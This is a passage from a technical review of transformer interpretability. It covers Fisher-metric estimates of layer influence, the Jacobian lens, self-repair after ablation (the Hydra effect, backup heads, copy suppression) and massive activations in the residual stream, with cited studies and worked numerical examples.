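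$$d^\top G\, d = \sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - m)^2, \qquad m = \sum_i p_i\, \Delta z_i.$$

For one known update this saves nothing. An ordinary forward pass with the update removed costs no more and gives the exact KL divergence.

The metric takes less computation per change when there are many candidate changes to score at the same place. To multiply $G$ by a vector $v$, Wang and colleagues run the later layers twice, with the stream shifted slightly forwards and backwards along $v$, and compute $Jv$ from the difference. They apply $H$ using only the 1,000 most probable tokens, then multiply by $J^\top$ with one backward pass. They use 140 such products to find the 50 most sensitive directions. Scoring another change then takes only 50 inner products.

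Picozzi also describes a version that runs one backward pass for each of the most probable tokens. A backward pass gives derivatives at every layer, so a few hundred passes could give an approximate metric for the whole network on one text. That is far more passes than removing each layer in turn would take, but far fewer than studying every neuron would take.

Leaving out improbable tokens discards part of the metric, and how much depends on the text. In Picozzi's measurements, the 512 most likely tokens held 90% of the probability on average. Wang and colleagues report that their shortcut kept almost all of the metric, but they selected texts on which the three most likely tokens held at least 70% of the probability. The same shortcut may lose more on texts where the model is less certain.

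### How attribution patching differs

Attribution patching also uses derivatives, but it requires choosing one output $Y$, such as the difference between two logits. If $g = \partial Y / \partial h$, the estimated effect of a change is

$$\Delta Y \approx g \cdot d.$$

The sign of the result shows whether an update helps or harms the chosen answer. The estimate from $G$ is never negative, but it covers the whole distribution over next tokens.

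The two are closely related. Let the chosen output be the log-probability of token $i$, with gradient $g_i$. Its attribution score $g_i \cdot d$ is the same as $\Delta z_i - m$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i\,(g_i \cdot d)^2.$$

The estimated KL divergence is half the average squared attribution score over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Without the squaring, this average is always zero, because the probabilities must add up to one.

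Either method can give a small value for a change that is large by the other. In the earlier three-token example, the update $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$ has an attribution score of 0.2 for the logit of token A, but a KL divergence of only 0.0002 nats. An update that moves probability between two of A's competitors could have a score of zero for A and a large KL divergence. In Picozzi's tests on autoencoder features, attribution patching better predicted how much selected tokens changed, while a ratio based on $G$ better predicted their share of the total change. Both methods treat the later layers as linear, so the warning by Zhang, Zheng and Wang about ignoring curvature applies to both.

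### Averaging the Jacobian over many texts

$J$ differs from text to text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it to find which words an intermediate vector generally disposes the model to say. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). For each layer, the average runs over 1,000 prompts, over source positions $t$, and over the current and later positions $t'$:

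$$\bar{J}_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(\bar{J}_l h_l)\big).$$

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with how it uses the concept in that context. Averaging over prompts is meant to isolate the general disposition. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

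The tuned lens is trained to match the next-token prediction, whereas the J-lens measures causal effects to first order, including effects on later tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses Stein's identity, a result from statistics, to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout of the later outputs. If the activations followed a normal distribution, the average derivative would equal the slope of the best least-squares linear fit. Residual streams have extreme coordinates that a normal distribution would not produce, so the derivative and the slope can differ in practice.

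The lens works best in the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readouts in roughly the first third of the layers as noisy and largely uninterpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it mainly identifies concepts that correspond to single tokens.

Averaging also makes the J-lens a poor substitute for $G$ as a measure of influence. Suppose a direction raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average derivative is zero, even though it changes the logit in every context. Averaging $G$ avoids this problem because the effects are squared before averaging. Picozzi averaged $G$ over four reference prompts and used the result to design steering updates. These updates changed predictions on continuations of the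 reference prompts about a third to a sixth as much as updates along the plain gradient, when both had the same strength on the prompts used to derive the updates.

### How uneven the sensitivity is

If the output were equally sensitive in every direction, $G$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the estimated KL divergence would depend only on the length of the change. Wang and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 Small departs from this, using 100 texts per layer. The eigenvalues of $G$ are the sensitivities along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is a soft count of the directions that matter, and would be 768 if all the eigenvalues were equal. The last column gives the part of $G$ that the closest multiple of the identity does not capture.

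| Layer | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Relative error of an even metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 29 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 117 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6, out of 4,096 dimensions. These values are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because the approximation for the larger models kept only 50 directions, which capped the rank at 50. The chosen texts also tend to give low ranks, because only a few next tokens are plausible in them.

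Length can still be a good guide when the metric is uneven. A random direction contains a little of every eigenvector, so the differences in sensitivity largely average out. With the values in the table, the sensitivities of random directions would have a standard deviation of about 57% of their mean at layer 3 and about 24% at layer 9. If updates pointed in random directions, twofold or threefold differences in length would usually outweigh this variation. Length is a poor guide when some updates line up with the few most sensitive directions and others are nearly perpendicular to them. How often this happens can't be determined from the eigenvalues alone.

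*Prompt Geometry* tested changes that a model might encounter in use. It took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token at a time with a similar one. It then compared several measures of how much the input embeddings changed with the KL divergence between the resulting predictions, averaged over both directions. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and this divergence, across pairs of versions of the same message.

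| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length of the change | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Length under $G$ at one version | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the lengths under $G$ at both versions | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Length under $G$ added up along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

This test puts ordinary length at a disadvantage as a predictor, because the replacements were chosen from a token's nearest neighbours and the resulting changes were all about the same size. The standard deviation of their lengths was only 15% of the mean in Qwen and 19% in GPT-2. Their effects varied much more, so most of the ranking had to come from differences in sensitivity. Layer updates vary more in length, so length could predict their effects considerably better.

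Steering experiments also indicate how much direction matters. Picozzi raised a chosen score by the same amount along its plain gradient and along a direction corrected using $G$ to disturb the prediction as little as possible. Over many small steps, following the plain gradient accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as following the corrected direction, depending on the model, the objective and the size of the change.

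FishBack, the steering method of Wang and colleagues, showed a much smaller advantage. They changed the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs", and measured the disturbance to unrelated tokens. Without the correction from $G$, the median disturbance was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, it was 1.8 times as large for Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times for Qwen3-8B. Three quarters of the way through these two models, the difference was no longer significant.

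The gap between the two studies has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues made much larger changes, raising the probability of the new verb form, relative to the old one, to as much as 90%. Their method also keeps a fixed share of the plain gradient in every step, which limits what the correction can achieve. And they counted only the effect on unrelated tokens, while Picozzi added up the whole divergence at each step.

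### Accuracy for small changes

Picozzi checked the formula by making small changes to the stream a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, then comparing the measured KL divergence with $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top G d$. The test covered 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With no constant fitted to the data, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

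Calculus predicts a result close to 1 for a sufficiently small change, so getting one mainly confirms that the calculation is right and that the layers are smooth enough at this scale. It does not show that the formula works for ablations.

In Picozzi's steering experiments, predictions made with $G$ became less accurate as the changes grew. Before each intervention, Picozzi used $G$ to predict how many times more disturbance the plain gradient would cause than the corrected direction. The measured ratio averaged 0.918 of the predicted one at the smallest of three strengths, and 0.860 and 0.755 at the two larger ones. Each ratio compares two KL divergences, so errors common to both cancel, and the estimates of the individual divergences may have been less accurate than the ratios.

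### Large updates and confident predictions

A layer's whole update is often not small. In GPT-2 XL, it may be about 30% as long as the stream. Removing such an update can change how the later layers respond, so $J$ changes as well as $H$.

Wang and colleagues derive a step length below which they can guarantee the accuracy of the estimate, but in artificial models simple enough for exact calculation, typical steering steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer. The direction calculated from $G$ was still almost the same as the best one, with a median cosine of at least 0.997. $G$ may therefore be useful for choosing a direction even for steps far too long for it to give the right KL divergence, though it could work less well in trained transformers.

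The estimate can also be inaccurate when the prediction is confident. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and an update changes the difference between their logits by 5. The estimate is 0.12 nats whichever way the difference moves. The true divergence is 0.86 nats, seven times the estimate, if the update favours the unlikely token, and 0.04 nats, a third of the estimate, if it favours the likely one.

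The three-layer example is an extreme case. With every layer present, the right answer's logit is 100 higher than the wrong answer's, so the wrong answer has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The pulled-back metric predicts that removing layer 2 causes a KL divergence of about $2 \times 10^{-40}$ nats, but the true value is 1.3 nats, and the answer changes. $J$ correctly includes the large amplification by layer 3, but the softmax is so flat here that $H$ is nearly zero, which keeps the prediction tiny. Attribution patching on the logit difference predicts a change of −101, which is exactly right because layer 3 is linear and the logit difference does not pass through the softmax.

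*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) uses the same kind of metric and deals with this by assumption. It generally assumes that every token has a positive probability. Close to certainty, it considers only predictions in which every token's probability exceeds a fixed minimum. Its constants depend on that minimum, which has to be very small for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

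### Flat regions and sharp transitions

The response of the later layers can change abruptly even when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose a feed-forward unit outputs zero until its input has risen by 2, and then outputs 10 times the excess. Its derivative at the starting point is zero, so $G$ includes no effect through this unit for a change of any size, but raising the unit's input by 3 makes it output 10.

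*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated linearly between the residual streams of two prompts after the first layer and ran the remaining layers at each step. The output hardly changed over long stretches, called stable regions, and changed sharply between them. Similar prompts tended to lie in the same stable region, and dissimilar prompts in different ones.

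Models with random weights did not have these regions. The boundaries became sharper during OLMo-7B's training, and they were sharper in larger models. A line between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. Most of these switches evidently have little effect on the output, so counting them would be a poor way to locate the boundaries.

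Related work calls the flat stretches around streams that occur on real text "activation plateaus". *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) credits Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) with the method of rotating an activation towards another direction while keeping its length constant, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. The changes can still be large. Rotating a vector by 20 degrees is equivalent to adding a vector 35% as long as the original.

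Shinkle and Heimersheim found in 2025 that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. The 2026 experiments therefore change the stream at layer 2 by default and measure the response at the second-to-last layer, rather than the last, which behaves atypically. If plateaus do grow with distance, then as a change gets larger, estimates from $G$ should become inaccurate sooner at early layers than near the output.

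The measurements in *Prompt Geometry* are consistent with this account, although they begin at the input embeddings. Along the line between two versions of a message, sensitivity was low at both ends and higher in between, rising to about 17 times its level at the ends in GPT-2 Small and about 2.7 times in Qwen3-0.6B. One explanation is that the line crosses a boundary between two stable regions. *Prompt Geometry* points out that the intermediate embeddings don't belong to any real token, so the models may simply be more sensitive to inputs unlike those they were trained on. The two explanations are compatible if training makes the network stable around real inputs.

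Plateaus can be consistent with Picozzi's accurate predictions for small changes. A plateau still slopes slightly, and $G$ measures that slope at the starting point. The slope gives little information about how far away the plateau's edge is or what lies beyond it.

In one of the bank messages, a customer writes "someone stole my card can you shut it down", and the edit replaces "you" with the French "Vous". Qwen then answers in French, which is the largest change in the prediction among the 50 variants. The edit ranked 32nd by ordinary length and 26th by length under $G$ at the original message. It ranked 2nd when the length under $G$ was added up along the line to the edited message, but that took six forward-mode passes, while running the edited message once gives the exact change in the prediction.

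## How later layers cancel or replace a change

The final residual vector is the sum of the embedding and all the updates, but removing one update also changes the later ones, because each layer computes its update from the stream it receives. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives the example of adding a vector $v$ at some layer, after which a later residual vector is not the old sum plus $v$, because every update written in between has changed. Writing the final vector as a sum doesn't guarantee anything about the effect of an intervention, since the output of a network without residual connections can also be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others.

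Suppose two layers write to a single coordinate, which the unembedding turns into the logit of the right answer. In a normal run, the first layer writes 10 and the second writes −9, leaving 1. Three different rules for the second layer would all produce this record:

| Rule for the second update | Normal run | Without the first update | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −10 |
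| −0.9 times the first update | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 |
| 1 minus the first update | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

The two updates are large but nearly cancel. Removing the first has a direct effect of −10 under every rule, but the total effect ranges from −10 to 0 depending on the rule. Under the last rule, the second layer lowers the answer by 9 when the first update is present and raises it by 1 when that update is removed. The second layer therefore appears to replace the first layer's contribution, although it follows the same straight-line rule in both runs.

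### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before completing the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They scored every attention and feed-forward layer in two ways. Let $i$ be the token that the intact model ranks first, and $\hat z_i$ its logit minus the average over the vocabulary. For an attention update $a_l$ at the last position, the two measures are

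$$\Delta_{\text{unembed},l} = \Big[\frac{a_l\,G\,W_U}{\sigma(h_L)}\Big]_i, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate},l} = \hat z_i(\text{normal run}) - \hat z_i(a_l \text{ replaced by } \tilde a_l),$$

where the first is also centred on the vocabulary average. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order in the second. Written this way, a helpful layer has a positive score on both.) The unembedding-based measure is the direct effect, with the normalisation divisor fixed, and the ablation-based measure is the total effect. The replacements $\tilde a_l$ came from 15 other prompts in the dataset. On average they reduced the layer's direct contribution to about zero, but the result varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

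Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so the ablation-based measure should be at least as large as the unembedding-based measure, which captures only the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the ablation-based measure was smaller. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers. The poor correlation in early layers is expected, because those layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect. But an ablation effect smaller than the direct effect is hard to explain unless later layers make up for the loss.

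McGrath and colleagues located the compensation by ablating one layer and recomputing the direct measure for all the later ones. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Several late feed-forward layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

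They then added up the changes in direct effect over all later layers, for every ablation and every prompt. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation was most regular at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from feed-forward layers that lowered the answer's logit less than they had before the ablation. Attention layers contributed a larger share when the ablated layer was an early one.

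This model behaved this way even though it had been trained without dropout, which was an earlier explanation for such behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training and so makes redundancy useful.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and Counterfact is a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

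$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, that effect showed no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation.

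### Backup heads

The clearest cases of replacement come from a test in which a model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the name. Eight other heads contribute more when the name movers are removed.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups, since they do little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much more ablating them matters once the name movers have been ablated. This raised the score for identifying the backups from 0.60 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

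Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backups are a separate kind of head, because on more general text they sometimes copy names in normal runs. They suggest that many heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest to respond also writes a signal that the task is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the second signal is missing, so a later head responds instead. In support of this idea, the backup heads start copying names when they are given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, the heads that continue repeated text don't seem to have backups, although Rushing and Nanda call that evidence anecdotal.

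### Components that push the answer down

Some self-repair occurs without another component replacing the ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's logit if earlier layers predict the token and it already appears in the text. This keeps the model from copying too confidently. When an earlier head that promotes the token is ablated, the later head suppresses the token less, which restores part of the lost logit. Copy suppression explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

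The late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla behaved similarly, and Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons in Llama-7B. They ablated a head near the end of the model and examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Often such a neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure.

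The neurons that repair a change vary with the text. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on at most 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly and that these changes mostly cancel out.

### Erasing earlier updates

If an ablation releases suppression, later layers must already be counteracting earlier ones in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by comparing the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles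 or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

A cosine of −0.2 means modest cancellation. If the two updates are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first, and their sum is 1.26 times as long as either, compared with 1.41 times for updates at right angles. Cancellation is stronger than this average in some directions. Patrawala and colleagues took the fifty directions that contributed most to an update and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change along each of them. Many responses clustered around −1, the value at which the next layer completely removes the change along that direction. Others clustered around 0.5, so the next layer strengthens those changes. The fifty directions account for a little over 15% of the update's variance, so most of the update could behave differently.

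The opposition depends on the previous update itself. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up that update in the next layer's input, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote an update in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. The last rule in the table behaves the same way. Training produces the pattern, which in OLMo 7B was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

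Direct logit attribution multiplies an update by the unembedding to measure what it adds to a token's logit, so it can overstate the influence of an update that later layers erase. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this with a first-layer head in a four-layer model, where later components remove the head's output from the stream. Under the second rule in the table, the method assigns +10 to the first layer and −9 to the second. These values are correct as direct contributions, but the first layer's update changes the output by only 1, so looking at that layer alone would overestimate its influence tenfold. For small changes, the pulled-back metric avoids this error because it includes the later layers' response.

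### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Part of the compensation involves no later layer at all. Let $S$ be the divisor in the final normalisation before an ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards. If a head's output reaches only the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the normalization divisor by about 2%, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. More than half of the head's direct effect therefore seems to have been compensated for. But the smaller divisor enlarges every logit, including those of competing tokens, which makes the prediction sharper without restoring the information the head supplied.

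Ablating a head usually shrinks the divisor. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping that token. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward sublayer in parallel within each layer, so no later sublayer could have caused the increase.

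Averaged across many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as a rough indication because they first limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although elsewhere the paper describes it as a share of the self-repair. If self-repair restores half of the direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair.

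### Adding up the responses

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the compensation into parts that add up to the whole. They ablated the attention heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary and John test, and measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the loss at the output, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose. $R$ is the release of copy suppression, $B$ is the change in direct contribution from all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from $B$, 0.32 from $R$ and the remaining 0.14 or so from $N$. $B$ captures more than replacement, because some of it comes from feed-forward layers that push the answer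 down less after the ablation.

Larger models compensated less. When the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored about 0.12. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression that could be removed, about 1.1 logits in normal runs compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

Gupta and colleagues also held selected heads at their normal outputs while recomputing the rest of the model, which prevented those heads from responding. The table gives the results in logits.

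| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, holding both groups at their normal outputs brings back nearly the whole loss. In the 12B model, holding the backup heads adds 0.30 logits to the loss, although attention heads had restored a net of only 0.07 logits. Some heads therefore reduce the loss while others increase it. For the two larger models, the losses in the last column exceed the direct contribution that was removed. This may be because the damage spreads further when these heads can't adjust, or because their normal outputs no longer suit the altered stream.

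Lad and colleagues found, by contrast, that models with more layers better withstand losing one. The two results are compatible, because a model can have many dispensable layers and still lack a substitute for one specific set of heads.

### Ablation as a dose

In these experiments, the experimenter changed a component and called whatever followed a repair. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a model into states that no text would produce, so some self-repair might be a side effect of the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues tested a related idea in October 2026 by varying the size of the change instead of only removing a component. On their axis, which runs from $+1$ for the normal activation $a$ to $-1$ for the activation $a'$ on the opposite statement, setting the component to $v$ gives it a dose of

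$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the 3 with an overall mean of 2 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the −1 that matches the activation on the false statement. For another pair with activations of 3 and 2.8, replacing the 3 with the same mean gives a dose of −9.

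Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers gave these neurons different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right answer. Between $-1$ and $+1$, the contribution of a direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

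$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of them. The paper calls these 52 counterweights because they support the answer less, or oppose it more, as the original signal gets stronger.

One such neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed about −2.9 logits on true statements in the normal run. According to the fitted line, its contribution rises to −1.8 at the midpoint and −0.6 at a full swap. An experimenter who moved the original neurons to the midpoint would record 1.2 logits of self-repair, even though the later neuron still followed the same line and still pushed the output away from the right answer.

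### How much comes from going out of range

Ahmad and colleagues' results show that self-repair can happen without pushing a model outside its normal range. The counterweights already respond to doses between $-1$ and $+1$, where every dose lies between two activations that occur on real text. The paper doesn't report what share of self-repair comes from leaving the normal range, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

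Complete reversals occur more often at doses beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues located a change of sign for 53 of the directions, and for 32 of these the sign changed only in that range. The response also levels off there for most directions, so the straight line overestimates the compensation.

How often ordinary ablations push the dose outside the range depends on the component. Mean-ablating two name movers in GPT-2 Small did so for 8% of sentence pairs with one head and 40% with the other. In the four larger models, the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value. These figures don't measure how often the activation was abnormal, because the range is specific to each pair. In the example above, the value 2 is ordinary for the neuron but has a dose of −9 for one pair.

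Resample ablation has a different problem. If half of the replacement texts are true and half are false, about half of the draws hardly change the component and the rest reverse its signal. This could explain some of the variation that McGrath and colleagues saw between replacements, although they ablated whole layers on questions with many possible answers.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting it does.

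They argue that a fixed opposition, present before any ablation, is the single explanation for self-repair. The evidence is strongest for the Mary and John test, whose heads other researchers had already identified. Of the ten heads that could respond to a change in the two name movers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. These seven include five of the seven backup heads tested, so those five need no separate mechanism to turn them on. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next.

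This evidence is not enough to support a single explanation for all self-repair. The 81 directions in the true-or-false experiments were chosen because they write words related to truth and falsity. A curve also predicted results at doses left out of the fit better than a straight line did, although the curvature was small. The authors acknowledge that some components elsewhere may become active only after an ablation.

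### What this means for measuring influence

Ablation measures the effect of replacing a component's output with a particular value, including any compensation by later layers. An engineer who wants to delete a layer needs to know this combined effect. It is a less reliable guide to what the component does in the intact model, where later layers are not compensating for its absence.

Self-repair distorts comparisons of size with influence mainly because it varies between components. Suppose two updates have direct effects of 1.0 and 0.5. If later layers compensate for 70% of each effect when the update is removed, the measured effects are 0.30 and 0.15, and the ranking stays the same. If they compensate for 90% of the first and 20% of the second, the measured effects are 0.10 and 0.40, and the ranking reverses. Rushing and Nanda expect most searches for important components to work despite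 this, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. They see a greater risk of misjudging components near the cut-off for importance.

Changing an update by several small amounts within its natural range gives more information than deleting it once. It shows whether later layers respond in proportion to the change or only after it passes some threshold. Holding those layers at their normal outputs in a separate run then shows how much their response contributes to the effect. Without such tests, it is unclear why ablating a large update has little effect. The update may lie in directions that don't affect the output, later layers may erase it on every run, or other components may replace it only when it is missing. The weak correlations between angular change and lost accuracy in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo could come from any mixture of the three.

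## The largest activations and what they do

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the median was 0.2 and the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

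The largest activations appear in the same few coordinates on every text, and only at a few tokens. In Llama-2-7B they are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at the first token, while Mistral-7B and Phi-2 also have them at other punctuation and at words like "of" and "and". In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found exceptions. OLMo-2-7B has none of these activations, and Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models have some at words such as "polished" and "cold".

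Some coordinates are moderately large at most tokens, but these are distinct from massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations.

### How layers write and remove them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the largest activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward sublayer of the second layer writes these values in a single step. Later updates to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values stay nearly constant through most of the network. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 31, the second to last, then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the stream back to its normal range. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 writes the values and the last two layers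 remove them. In Phi-2 and OPT, the values build up more gradually, over many layers.

The feed-forward sublayers of Llama models multiply pairs of linear readings of their input. At the affected tokens, this makes the output at an affected coordinate $k$ roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2,$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Because of the square, tripling the input's component along $s$ makes the output nine times as large. The affected coordinates share almost the same $s$, so they grow together and keep nearly fixed proportions. The four values from Llama-2-7B fit this: they form two pairs, presumably one per token, with ratios of 1.69 and 1.68.

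The first token lines up with $s$ because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map moves it towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

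The multiplication makes the values larger, but they can become large without it. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch, the largest activation reached 3,818 with the standard feed-forward design and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward sublayers.

### How one token distorts averages

In a hypothetical text of 100 tokens, the residual stream has length 10 at each of the 99 ordinary tokens, and every layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. At the first token, one layer writes 1,000 into an unused coordinate, a middle layer adds an ordinary update of length 5, and a late layer removes the 1,000.

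| Layer | Average relative change | Average update length divided by average stream length | Average angular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the large value | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.114 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Removes the large value | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.114 |

Ordinary tokens change by the same amount in all three layers, with a relative change of 0.5 and an angular change of 0.106. Dividing the average change by the average stream length makes the middle layer look half as active as it is, because the first token alone doubles the average stream length. Averaging the per-token ratios avoids this but exaggerates the change in the layer that writes the large value. Angular change is distorted least because it can't exceed 2 at any token, which means one token in 100 can add at most 0.02 to the average.

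Large activations distort comparisons between tokens more. If two vectors share a coordinate of 1,000 and the rest of each vector has length 10, their cosine similarity is at least 0.9998, even if those remaining parts point in opposite directions. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves the general result that the directions of two vectors converge as a shared coordinate grows.

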